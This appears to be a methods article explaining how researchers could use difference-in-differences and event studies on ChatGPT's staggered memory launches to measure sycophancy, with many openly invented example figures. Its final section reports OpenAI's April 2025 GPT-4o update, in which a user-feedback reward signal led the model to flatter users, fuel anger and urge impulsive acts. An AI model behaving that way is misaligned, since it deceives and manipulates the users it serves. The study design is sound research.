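Paying users are probably heavier users, and heavy users may react more to whatever is happening in their region. Suppose 60% of paying users and 20% of Free users are heavy users. Suppose also that, for reasons unrelated to memory, the share of heavy users with repeated sycophancy rises by 0.3 points more outside Europe than in Europe, while the share of light users with it rises equally in both regions. The bias is 0.18 points for paying users (60% of 0.3) but only 0.06 for Free users (20% of 0.3), so the subtraction would leave a bias of 0.12 points.

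Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that adjusting each comparison for heavy use and then subtracting generally fails. The adjusted figure for paying users would describe a population with 60% heavy users, and the one for Free users a population with 20%, so the biases would still not cancel. Researchers have to reweight the Free users so that 60% of them are heavy users too. The bias is then 0.18 points in both comparisons, and subtracting removes it.

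In general, researchers need to make three groups resemble paying users outside Europe: paying Europeans, Free users outside Europe and Free Europeans. Liu's method matches each treated person to similar people in each of the three other groups. He tested it on data from a study of a 2003 insurance programme for tobacco growers in one Chinese county. The comparison groups were farmers elsewhere and households that grew no tobacco. A regression like the one in the original study implied that the insurance raised net saving at first and lowered it five years later. With matching, Liu found no significant effect in any year after the launch.

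### From being offered memory to using it

The estimate of 0.5 points is an intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone who was offered chat-history reference, including people who turned it off immediately, with everyone who was not. This keeps users' choices out of the comparison, but it dilutes the effect on those who used the feature.

Suppose 80% of subscribers outside Europe kept it on, and it did nothing to the other 20%. The 0.5 points must then come entirely from the 80%:

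effect on users who kept it on = 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 percentage points

The triple difference of 0.4 would give a result of 0.5 points. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) point out in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* that a policy often affects only a fraction of the group that researchers count as treated, so the effect on that fraction is larger than the measured one.

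The 0.5-point figure would be more useful to OpenAI or a regulator deciding whether to release such a feature, because some people will always turn it off. The 0.625-point figure would be more useful to a user deciding whether to leave it on, though it is an average for people who chose to keep the feature and may not apply to someone inclined to turn it off.

Dividing by 80% is correct only if the offer had no effect on people who turned the feature off. Some of them may have used it for a week and stopped because it flattered them. If the feature raised the share by an average of 0.1 points among the 20% who turned it off, they account for 0.02 of the 0.5 points, and the effect on the others is 0.6 points rather than 0.625. OpenAI's records of when each user changed the setting would show how serious this problem is.

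Researchers should not measure the effect on users directly by dropping everyone who turned the feature off and comparing the rest with all Europeans. No European could turn it off in April, so the European group would still include people who would have done so.

### Europe's default as an instrument

In June 2025, unlike in April, people in both regions could use the new feature. Free users in the European group had to opt in to the lighter version, while most others with memory enabled got it automatically.

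Researchers could use this default as an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by changing how many people use a feature. Many people never change a default, so far more Free users outside Europe than in Europe probably had the feature.

Suppose that in June 85% of eligible Free users outside Europe used it and 30% of those in Europe did, a gap of 55 percentage points. Suppose also that the share with repeated sycophancy rose by 0.22 points more outside Europe than in Europe between May and June. If the gap in use caused this difference, then:

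effect on users who follow the default = 0.22 ÷ 0.55 = 0.4 percentage points

The result applies to people who would have the feature if it were on by default and would not if it were off. It doesn't apply to enthusiasts who would turn it on anyway or to people who would always turn it off. Still, if a regulator required companies to ask users before turning the feature on, the people who follow the default are the ones whose exposure would change.

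The calculation assumes that, without the feature, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both regions between May and June. The default must also strongly affect how many people use the feature. OpenAI showed European Free users a prompt about the feature, and if most of them accepted, use would differ little between the regions.

The default must affect sycophancy only by changing who uses the feature. The prompt could break this condition. A European who saw it might open the memory settings for the first time, find old saved memories and delete some. If the deletions reduced sycophancy, the estimate would wrongly include that reduction as an effect of having chat-history reference turned off.

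The method also requires that nobody react to the default by doing the opposite. Someone might accept memory when asked but turn it off in annoyance when it is on by default. Such people are probably rare, but they would use memory in Europe and not elsewhere, so the estimate would count its effect on them with the wrong sign.

The calculation also assumes that the feature has the same average effect in both regions on people who would use it whatever the default. Suppose they make up 30% of users in each region, and the feature raises their rate of repeated sycophancy by 0.6 points. This adds 0.18 points in both regions and cancels out. But if the effect on these users were 0.9 points in Europe, they would add 0.27 points there, and the difference between the regions would shrink from 0.22 to 0.13. The calculation would then give 0.24 points instead of 0.4, even though the effect on people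 whose use depends on the default had not changed.

Even a sound estimate from June would apply to a weaker feature than the one paying users received in April. TechRadar's *Free ChatGPT users can finally stop re-explaining themselves in every session* reported that ChatGPT remembered days of conversations for Free users and months for subscribers. The default also differed for Plus and Pro users after 9 May, so researchers could repeat the calculation for the fuller version.

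Only OpenAI knows what share of users had the feature on in each region. Without those shares, an outside researcher could estimate the effect of the default (0.22 points) but not the effect of using memory.

### How many users a study needs

A real effect can be too small to see among the random differences between users. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't. The difference-in-differences estimate combines four averages, and each adds its own noise. If users are independent of one another and each of the four cells (a region in one period) contains *n* different users, the number needed is approximately:

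*n* = 7.85 × 4 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the base rate (the share of users with the outcome), and *d* is the effect researchers want to detect. The 4 is the number of cells, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for 5% significance and 80% power.

The sample size needed depends heavily on the base rate. This table gives the size needed to detect a 10% relative rise, such as from 5.0% to 5.5%.

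| Base rate | Rise to detect (percentage points) | Users per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.015 | About 2.1 million |
| 5% | 0.5 | About 60,000 |

The lower rate is the share of weekly users for whom OpenAI reported possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A study of an outcome this rare would need millions of users, and only OpenAI could run it. If the rate were 5%, closer to the invented example, a study would still need far more people than have ever donated their chats to researchers.

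With 500 volunteers per cell and a base rate of 5%, the smallest rise a study could reliably detect is to about 11%. Such a study could therefore show whether memory doubles the rate of repeated sycophancy, but not whether memory increases the rate by a tenth.

Following the same users through both periods reduces the number needed, because each person's lasting habits cancel out. If the correlation between a user's outcomes before and after the launch is 0.5, the number halves to about 30,000 per region at the 5% base rate. Choosing users who had expressed a doubtful belief before the launch also helps, because sycophancy should be more common in their conversations.

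Two other parts of the design further increase the number of users needed. The triple difference combines eight averages instead of four, so detecting an effect of the same size takes about twice as many users per cell and, with twice as many cells, about four times as many in total. Using the June default as an instrument takes about 3.3 times as many users as comparing a region where everyone has the feature with one where nobody does, because the default changes whether only 55% of users have it.

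Labelling errors can increase the required sample size even more when the outcome is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the users who have the outcome and wrongly flags 2% of the others. At a base rate of 5%, the number of users needed per cell rises from about 60,000 to 115,000. At 0.15%, it rises from 2.1 million to about 48 million, because false positives outnumber true positives by more than sixteen to one.

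### Why the real uncertainty is larger

These sample sizes assume that users are independent. But people in the same country read the same news, have the same holidays and mostly write in the same language, so their chats may become more or less sycophantic at the same time. If so, ten thousand Danish users provide less information than ten thousand independent users.

Bertrand and colleagues showed how misleading it can be to ignore this. They took survey data on women's wages in the 50 American states from 1979 to 1999 and invented laws, each applying to 25 randomly chosen states from a randomly chosen year. Because the laws were invented, a sound method should have found a significant effect about 5% of the time. When they treated each woman as independent, they found one 67.5% of the time. When they allowed for similarities among women in the same state and year, they still found one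 44% of the time.

The remaining errors arose because wages in a state tend to stay high or low for several years, and a law, once passed, stays in force. Twenty-one years of data from one state therefore provide much less information than 21 independent observations. When the researchers switched the invented laws on and off at random each year, the rate of false findings fell to 5%.

A study of ChatGPT could have the same problem if it used daily data. Eight weeks of daily figures from 100 countries make 5,600 observations, but if a country's rate on Tuesday is much like its rate on Monday, most of them add little information. Bertrand and colleagues found that averaging each group's data into one figure before the change and one after it works well even with few groups, provided researchers adjust the test for the small number of groups. For ChatGPT, this would leave two figures per country.

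#### One delay for 32 countries

Roth and colleagues advise researchers to group their data at the level at which treatment was independently assigned. OpenAI set one delay for all 32 countries in the European group, so by that rule they count as one waiting group. Averaging by country would be enough if OpenAI had decided separately for each country whether to delay the feature.

Whether this matters depends on how much outcomes in European countries move together. Suppose random events typically shift each country's outcome by 0.3 points (the standard deviation). If the events are separate, such as a Danish television programme about chatbots or a Polish election, their effects largely cancel, and the average of 32 equally large countries shifts by only about 0.05 points. If the events affect all of Europe equally, the average shifts by the full 0.3 points.

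If the invented estimate of 0.5 points now came from a million users in each cell, treating users as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.58 points, which looks conclusive. But if the change in each of the two regions also includes a region-wide shock, typically of 0.3 points, the interval becomes −0.3 to 1.3 points, and another ten million users would barely narrow it. The data would then be compatible with memory making sycophancy slightly rarer or with an effect more than twice the estimate.

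*Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes* (Conley and Taber, 2011) studies this problem for policies that only a few places adopt. It shows that the estimate is right on average but does not converge on the true value as researchers add comparison groups, because random events in the few places that adopted the policy never average out. The paper's solution is to estimate the usual size of these events from the many places that did not adopt it.

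One example is a scholarship that Georgia introduced in 1993 for students with good grades, which was estimated to have raised college attendance by 7.8 percentage points. The usual method, which groups people by state, gave a confidence interval of 5.8 to 9.7 points. But Georgia was the only state in the comparison that had changed its policy, and attendance in individual states among the 41 others often moved by several points for no obvious reason. Accounting for that variation widened the interval to between −1 and 21 points.

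Researchers could adapt the idea to ChatGPT by comparing other blocs of countries, such as Latin America or South-East Asia. These blocs all got chat-history reference in April, so if memory has a similar effect everywhere, differences in how their outcomes changed would show how much a bloc's outcomes change for other reasons. Random sets of 32 countries from around the world would be unsuitable because they have less in common than European countries, and the random events affecting them would cancel out more.

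There are few such blocs, so it is hard to rule out chance. If researchers compared Europe with six others, Europe's change would be the smallest of the seven by chance one time in seven, or 14%. That is well above the usual 5% threshold, however large the gap between Europe and the others.

Comparing the launch with earlier periods runs into much the same limit. Researchers could measure how much the gap between Europe and other regions changed from one four-week period to the next when there was no difference in memory. But Europeans got saved memories only around early September 2024, which leaves seven full periods before 10 April 2025, and so six earlier changes to compare with the one at launch. Even if the change at launch was by far the largest, the chance of it ranking first by luck is again roughly one in seven.

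Roth and colleagues describe an alternative to treating Europe as a random draw. Researchers accept that Europe had its own events that April, treat these as a violation of parallel trends, and report the range of effects that are possible if the violation was no larger than a stated size. If Europe could have drifted from the other regions by up to 0.3 points, the invented estimate of 0.5 becomes a range of 0.2 to 0.8 points, widened slightly by the uncertainty from sampling users. That range would still support the conclusion that memory increased sycophancy, but only for readers who accept 0.3 points as the limit.

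The best remedy is to study more launches. The European wait of 2025 is a single event, but the 2024 and 2026 launches left different sets of countries waiting, in different months and amid different outside events. If sycophancy recurred less often in the waiting countries each time, a coincidence in Europe in spring 2025 would no longer be a convincing explanation.

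## How would an event study follow the effect across several launch dates?

An event study estimates the effect of memory separately for each week before and after a group's launch. A single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish an effect that stays at half a point for four weeks from one that climbs steadily from zero to one point over the same period, because both average half a point.

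### The event-study equation

Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, set out the regression that researchers usually use. For ChatGPT it would be:

*Y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + Σ *β*ₖ*D*ᵏᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

- *Y*ᵢₜ is the outcome for user *i* in week *t*. It could be 1 if ChatGPT endorsed a false belief that week which the user had stated before 10 April 2025, and 0 if it did not.
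- *α*ᵢ is the user effect. It covers everything about a user that stays the same, such as a lasting habit of asking for praise.
- *λ*ₜ is the week effect. It covers everything that affects all users equally in a given week, such as a change to the model.
- *D*ᵏᵢₜ is 1 if week *t* is *k* weeks after the user's launch week, and 0 otherwise. For a subscriber in Montreal, whose launch week began on 10 April, *D*³ is 1 only in the week of 1 May.
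- *β*ₖ is the effect of the feature *k* weeks after launch. For weeks before launch, *k* is negative and *β*ₖ should be close to zero.
- *ε*ᵢₜ is whatever remains, including chance.

The sum leaves out the week just before launch (*k* = −1), so each remaining coefficient is a difference from that week. If *β*₂ is 0.006, the share of users whose false belief ChatGPT endorsed was 0.6 percentage points higher in the third week with the feature than it would have been without it.

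The regression needs groups with different launch dates. If every account had got the feature on 10 April, *k* = 2 would always mean the week of 24 April, and no calculation could separate memory's effect from that of the faulty GPT-4o update of 25 April. European users were still waiting for the feature, so their data make it possible to estimate the week effect.

Each week's outcome also has to be measured using only that week's chats. Suppose researchers instead measured whether a user got sycophantic replies in at least two chats over the past 28 days. At the end of the first week after launch, three-quarters of that period would still be from before the launch, so an effect that arrived all at once would seem to build up over a month.

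### What the plot would look like

Researchers plot the coefficients in order, with weeks since launch along the bottom. These invented figures, in percentage points, show three patterns.

| Pattern | Week −2 | Week −1 | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Builds up | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fades | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

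An immediate jump would suggest that the text in the context is responsible. A gradual rise would suggest that the user's beliefs are changing or that memory is collecting more material. The effect might fade if users noticed the flattery and corrected it, or turned the feature off. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) found a similarly short-lived effect among American households, which spent more in the month after a tax rebate, but detected no extra spending after that. A plot could also show a jump in the first week and a slow rise afterwards.

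A slope can also come from a gradual rollout. Suppose the feature raises the share by 0.8 points as soon as an account gets it, but another quarter of accounts get it each week. If researchers date every account from 10 April, they will find effects of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 points, the same figures as in the "builds up" row. They might then conclude that memory gradually entrenches false beliefs, although the estimate rose only because OpenAI was giving the feature to more accounts. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) shows that wrongly recorded treatment dates bias the standard regression even when the effect is the same for everyone, and offers a correction. Using the date each account got the feature would avoid the problem.

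The plot can also mislead by chance because it shows many estimates. If twelve weekly estimates each have a 95% confidence interval and their errors are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one interval misses its true value. Researchers should therefore judge the overall shape rather than focus on the most striking week. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) treats the effect as a single curve over time and extends this approach to several launch dates.

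### Old chats as a starting dose

Of two people who got chat-history reference on the same day, one might have had two years of conversations for ChatGPT to draw on, while the other might have joined in March. The equation above gives both the same *β*₀, so it averages the effect of having a long chat history at launch with that of having a short one.

Researchers can separate them by grouping users by the number of chats they had stored on 9 April, then comparing subscribers outside Europe with Europeans still waiting for the feature in the same group. The figures here are also invented.

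| Chats stored on 9 April | Change outside Europe | Change in the European group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10–99 | +1.1 | +0.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 or more | +2.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 |

The count must stop at the same date in both regions and exclude deleted and temporary chats, which ChatGPT could not draw on.

A table like this would show that the feature affects people with long histories more, but not that the long history is the reason. People with hundreds of chats may discuss more personal subjects, and might have reacted more strongly even if ChatGPT had remembered only their last ten conversations. It may be more informative to compare users by when they stated the belief than by how much they had written. In Rehberger's account, the record of recent chats went back about 40 conversations. If that was a general limit, someone who had explained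 a theory of gravity 38 chats before the launch still had it in the record, while someone who had done so 42 chats before did not. Those two people should be much alike. The comparison would work only for a few days, because each new chat pushes an old one out of the record. A summary elsewhere in memory might also preserve the theory even when the record doesn't include it.

Bands that researchers choose by hand can miss the characteristic that matters. *A Fixed-Effects Causal Forest for Staggered Adoption* (2026) estimates how effects vary with many characteristics at once, provided that researchers measured them before the treatment. For ChatGPT, these could include the number of stored chats, the share of those chats about relationships, and the age of the account. This needs a lot of data, because each type of user must be common both among those who have the feature and among those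 waiting for it.

*Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) presents a method for outcomes such as yes or no that accounts for each person's past outcomes. It similarly requires the comparison group to include every sequence of past outcomes that occurs in the treated group. Eight weekly yes-or-no outcomes can form 256 sequences, so a study with a few hundred donated chat histories could not meet this condition without shortening the period.

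### Why the standard regression fails when effects grow

Many studies replace the weekly coefficients with a single one:

*Y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + *τD*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *D*ᵢₜ is 1 in every week from the user's launch onwards, and *τ* is meant to be the average effect. Economists call this two-way fixed effects, after the user effects and week effects. It works well when there is one launch date and a group that goes without the feature throughout the study, but its estimate can be badly wrong when there are several launch dates.

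Suppose memory's effect grows by 0.2 percentage points each week after launch. One group gets the feature at week 0, and a second group of the same size gets it at week 4. Nothing else changes, and researchers measure the outcome just before each launch and at week 8.

| Group | Week 0 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (launch at week 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Late (launch at week 4) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

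From week 0 to week 4, the early group rises by 0.8 points and the late group, which is still waiting, does not change. The difference is 0.8, which is correct.

From week 4 to week 8, the late group has the feature and its outcome rises by 0.8 points. The early group's outcome also rises by 0.8 points, because the feature's effect on it is still growing. If researchers use the early group as the comparison, they estimate an effect of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, although the true effect on the late group is 0.8 points. Borusyak and colleagues call this a "forbidden comparison" because it uses people who already have the feature to estimate what would have happened without it.

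The standard regression combines both comparisons. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon proved that its estimate is always a weighted average of such two-group comparisons, a result that *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains. There can be comparisons of each launch group with people who never get the treatment, of early groups with later ones that are still waiting, and of later groups with early ones that already have it. In this example only the last two kinds exist, and each has half the weight:

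*τ* = ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4 percentage points

The true average over the three cases in which a group had the feature is (0.8 + 1.6 + 0.8) ÷ 3, or about 1.07 points. The regression gives less than half of that, and less than any of the three effects. Writing the same estimate in terms of those effects shows why:

*τ* = 1 × 0.8 − ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.4

The early group's effect at week 8 has a negative weight, so a larger long-run increase in sycophancy lowers the estimate. If that effect were 3.0 points instead of 1.6, the regression would give −0.3, which would suggest that memory reduces sycophancy even though it increased sycophancy in every group and period.

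When effects fade, the regression overstates them instead. If the effect were 1.6 points after four weeks and 0.8 after eight, the regression would give 2.0, more than either. Something similar happened in research on tax rebates, where Borusyak and colleagues found that an earlier regression gave too much weight to spending in the first week and negative weight to some later weeks. Their estimates were about half as large as the earlier ones.

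The regression is correct if the effect arrives at once and stays the same. If the effect is 0.8 points in all three cases, the weighted estimate is also 0.8. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows more generally that using already treated groups for comparison isn't a problem when effects are stable. But researchers run an event study because they don't know whether memory's effect is stable.

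#### How often this matters in practice

Published results are usually less fragile than the example. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers, comparing the standard regression with two newer methods. The sign of the estimate changed in about 15% of comparisons with one method and 12% with the other. After allowing for noise, which explained some of these changes, he put the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 2.4% and 0.7%, respectively.

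Negative weights are a bigger concern for a study of ChatGPT than for the typical paper in Hull's sample, in which about 40% of units never received the treatment. Those units provide a clean comparison throughout. Adding an equally large never-treated group to the example would double the estimate from 0.4 to 0.8, but nearly every ChatGPT user eventually gets each memory feature. Negative weights make up 25% of the total weight in the example, ignoring signs, compared with typically only 1.4% in Hull's sample.

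### Weekly coefficients can fail too

The event-study equation solves part of the problem because its separate coefficient for each week lets the effect grow. But the equation still assumes that the effect *k* weeks after launch is the same for every launch group. Abraham and Sun showed that if the effect differs between groups, the coefficient for one week can pick up effects from other weeks. The coefficients for weeks before launch can then differ from zero even when the groups' earlier trends were identical.

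In a test on 2,813 patients from an American survey of older people, the usual regression suggested that going to hospital lowered patients' medical spending and raised their earnings. Estimating a separate effect for each group of patients, grouped by date of hospital stay, reversed the sign of both estimates.

The same assumption would be hard to defend for chat-history reference, which was on by default outside Europe and off by default in it. Four weeks after launch, far fewer Europeans probably used it, so the average effect of the launch there should be smaller. Suppose it was 0.3 points after four weeks in Europe, compared with 0.8 elsewhere, and the true effect outside Europe after eight weeks was 1.6. At week 8, the gap between the groups' changes would be 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 points. The regression would assume that Europeans had the same four-week effect as everyone else, and add it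 back:

estimated effect after eight weeks = 1.3 + 0.8 = 2.1 percentage points

That is half a point too high. The week 8 figure depends on this assumption, while the week 4 figure is based on people who were actually still waiting, and nothing in the output would show the researcher this difference.

If everyone in the data eventually gets the feature, the regression also can't separate a steady rise in sycophancy caused by memory from a steady rise happening everywhere. A user's weeks since launch always equal the calendar week minus their launch week, so researchers could add 0.1 points per week to memory's effect, subtract 0.1 per week from the week effects, adjust the user effects, and fit the data equally well. They therefore have to fix one more coefficient, for example by assuming no difference between two particular weeks before launch. In the tax rebate data, Borusyak and colleagues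 found that the results depended heavily on which coefficients they fixed.

### Three better estimators

The newer methods all avoid using people who already have the feature as a comparison group. They differ in whom they use instead and how much of the earlier data they use.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each launch group *g* in each week *t*. In the simplest case, without adjusting for users' characteristics, the calculation is:

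effect(*g*, *t*) = change in group *g* from the week before its launch to week *t* − the same change among users still waiting in week *t*

Researchers then average these effects, by weeks since launch or overall, using weights that are never negative. The method assumes that users don't change their behavior in anticipation of the launch, and that without it, both groups would have followed parallel trends from the last week before launch onwards. Researchers can relax the second assumption by giving more weight to waiting users who resemble those in the launch group. For instance, if waiting Europeans used ChatGPT less for personal advice than the launch group did, the Europeans who did use it for advice would count for more.

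Abraham and Sun keep the regression but give each launch group its own set of weekly coefficients. They then average the coefficients for the same number of weeks since launch, weighting each group by its size. *An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024) shows that each coefficient compares a launch group's change with the change among people who are never treated. ChatGPT has no such people, so the last group to get the feature has to serve as the comparison, and the data have to end when that group gets it. The method needs the same two assumptions, but it allows effects to differ between groups and change over time.

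Borusyak and colleagues predict what would have happened without the feature, which they call imputation.

1. They estimate the user effects and week effects using only observations without the feature.
2. They add the two together to predict each treated user's outcome without the feature.
3. They subtract the prediction from the actual outcome and average the differences.

The first step makes the estimates more precise by using every week before launch instead of only the last one. If a group's weekly figures vary independently, using the average of eight pre-launch weeks instead of a single week reduces the variance of the before-and-after change by 44%. In the tax rebate study, the confidence intervals from Abraham and Sun's method were 2 to 3.5 times as long as this method's. But the method also requires the groups to have been on parallel trends in all those earlier weeks. OpenAI updated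 GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, two weeks before the launch. If that update changed ChatGPT's behaviour more in English than in other languages, it would distort a baseline that averages February and March, but not one taken from the first week of April.

For April 2025 alone, with one period before the launch and one after, all three methods give the same answer as the simple subtraction. In the example with launches at weeks 0 and 4, all three give the correct 0.8 points for the early group at week 4. None gives an estimate for week 8, because nobody is still waiting for the feature by then. Leaving week 8 blank is more useful than reporting the 0.4 or the 2.1, because it shows readers that the evidence stops before that week.

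The safer methods need more data. Hull found that standard errors were on average 40% larger with Callaway and Sant'Anna's averaging method than with the standard regression, and 9% larger with imputation. To match the regression's precision, a study would need about twice as many users with the averaging method and about a fifth more with imputation.

All these methods also assume that treatment is permanent, but ChatGPT users can turn memory off. Researchers can satisfy the assumption by defining treatment as being offered the feature, since OpenAI did not withdraw the offer.

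### Who was still waiting after each launch

The estimators work only while a suitable group is waiting, so the launch dates determine how many weeks a study can cover.

| Launch | Who got the feature | Closest group still waiting | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2024: saved memories | Plus outside Europe and Korea | Plus in Europe and Korea | 16–18 weeks |
| 10 April 2025: chat-history reference | Plus and Pro outside the European group | Plus and Pro in the European group | 4 weeks |
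| 8–9 May 2025: the same feature, off by default | Plus and Pro in the European group | Free users | Under 4 weeks |
| 3 June 2025: lighter version | Free users | None on personal plans | None |
| 4 June 2026: dreaming version 3 | Plus and Pro in the United States | Plus and Pro elsewhere | At least 8 days |

Comparing paying users in both regions gives four weekly coefficients for the April 2025 launch. From 9 May, no paying subscribers were still waiting for the feature, apart from those in organisations, whose launch date is unclear. Free users can extend the comparison by almost four weeks, because they didn't get their own version until then.

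This change of comparison group could itself shift the estimated effect. In the invented figures used earlier, the share with repeated sycophancy rose by 1.2 points among paying users outside Europe, 0.7 among waiting Europeans and 0.6 among Free users outside Europe. The estimated effect is therefore 0.5 points against the Europeans and 0.6 against the Free users. A plot that switched from the Europeans to the Free users in the fifth week would rise by 0.1 points even if memory's effect had not changed. Researchers should draw a separate line for each comparison group and check whether the lines agree in the first four weeks. If they do, the Free users are a more credible comparison group for the next four.

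Data that begin after a launch can also bias the standard regression. Suppose a researcher studying the June 2025 launch collects chats from 15 May onwards and includes subscribers outside Europe. Those subscribers had the feature throughout the study period, so the regression would use them as a comparison even though their own effect might still be growing. In Hull's sample, sign changes between the standard regression and the averaging method were 7.3 points more common for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of units treated from the start. The researcher should leave those subscribers out.

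### Behaviour that takes months to form

A four-week comparison can't show what happens after six months, even with millions of users. Suppose one research team believes that memory's effect grows by 0.2 percentage points a week without limit, while another believes that it levels off at 2 points, following a typical curve, 2 × (1 − e^(−weeks/8)). Both teams would expect an effect of about 0.8 points at four weeks, but at 26 weeks the first would expect 5.2 points and the second about 1.9.

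| Weeks since launch | Steady growth | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 26 | 5.20 | 1.92 |

In the first four weeks the two predictions never differ by more than about 0.04 points, which would be hard to detect. After six months they differ by more than 3 points, but by then no users are still waiting for the feature, so there is no comparison group. Finding no effect in the first four weeks would not rule out a later one.

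Researchers who want a later estimate need a further assumption. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) describes the lack of waiting groups in later periods and studies estimation when effects can vary only within limits. In a simple version of this idea, applied to the example in which Europeans had a smaller effect, researchers could assume that the four-week effect for Europeans is within 0.6 points of the 0.8 found elsewhere, rather than equal to it. That effect would then be between 0.2 and 1.4 points, and adding the observed gap of 1.3 gives an eight-week effect of 1.5 to 2.7 points. The range includes the true value of 1.6, but it is wide, and it would widen with each additional month that researchers tried to cover.

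Stored chats partly get around the problem. On the first day, a subscriber with two years of history had as much stored material as a new user would build up in two years. If the effect depends on how much ChatGPT has stored, comparing the bands shows part of the long-run effect straight away. The comparison can't show how two years of flattery informed by memory changes a person, because nobody had experienced that in April 2025.

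The 2024 launch is better suited to studying slow changes, since Plus users in Europe and Korea waited about four months for the feature. Saved memories were a weaker feature, but each user's list started empty and grew, so an event study could follow the effect as memories accumulated. For the stronger feature, the best long-run evidence is probably the difference in defaults between regions after 9 May 2025. Plotting the gap in outcomes between those regions over the following months would show the effect of turning the feature on by default.

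### The June 2026 upgrade as a change of dose

When version 3 of dreaming launched on 4 June 2026, American subscribers already had a memory that drew on their past chats. The launch expanded that memory, so the event-study coefficients would measure the effect of moving from the old system to the new one rather than the effect of gaining memory for the first time.

*Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) extends Goodman-Bacon's decomposition to treatments that differ in both date and dose. In that case, a single regression mixes comparisons based on timing with comparisons based on dose. For ChatGPT, it would be clearer to run a separate event study for each launch and report the results separately. If the 2025 launch raised the share by 0.5 points and the 2026 launch raised it by 0.3, the total effect is 0.8 points only if the first effect was still 0.5 a year later,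 with different models and subscribers.

Memory has no natural unit of dose either. Plus and Pro users got twice the memory capacity, but nobody knows whether that doubles the amount of personal information in a typical reply. The upgrade is also a bigger step for Free users. OpenAI wrote that it had offered dreaming to Plus and Pro users for some time but could only now give Free users a version good enough and cheap enough to run. If memory causes sycophancy and more memory causes more of it, sycophancy could rise more among Free users when version 3 reaches them than it did among subscribers, even without the extra capacity.

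Canadian subscribers are the best comparison in June 2026, although they had been using the first version of dreaming for 60 weeks. If that version's effect was still growing, it was probably growing at a similar rate in Canada and the United States, so subtracting the Canadian change from the American one would remove it. Europeans are a less suitable comparison because chat-history reference was off for them by default, so any remaining growth could differ from that in the United States.

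An event study of version 3 would have only a few weeks of usable data on either side of the launch. Memory also changed for Plus and Pro users on 5 May 2026, so only about four weeks before the launch reflect the version of memory that version 3 replaced. According to OpenAI's release notes, Plus users in the United States then began getting a personal finance feature on 26 June, which lets ChatGPT answer questions using their bank and investment accounts. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Events* (2024) recommends comparing only with people whom neither event has reached, and Canadians qualify until they get version 3. The Americans, however, would have both features from 26 June, so a study of Plus users should stop on 25 June. That leaves at most 22 days after the launch, and fewer if version 3 reached Canada sooner. American Pro users began getting the finance feature on 15 May,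 during the baseline weeks, so researchers should analyse them separately.

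## What else could explain a difference between the groups?

Difference-in-differences removes the effect of any event that changes both groups equally. But for several days in spring 2025, while Europeans were still waiting for the feature that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI called sycophantic. Memory may have made the sycophancy worse, so that version may have affected users with the feature more than those without it.

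### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it had improved when GPT-4o saves memories and how it solves scientific and technical problems, and had made "subtle changes" to how it responds. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

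On Tuesday afternoon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rollback to the previous version was complete for Free users and would "hopefully" reach paying users later that day, Fortune reported. Paying users therefore had the faulty model slightly longer, which would make memory look more harmful in a comparison between plans. Altman also blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", so the version OpenAI restored may have been somewhat sycophantic too.

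OpenAI explained the episode twice. In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it did not mention memory and wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI's second, more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to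 act on impulse.

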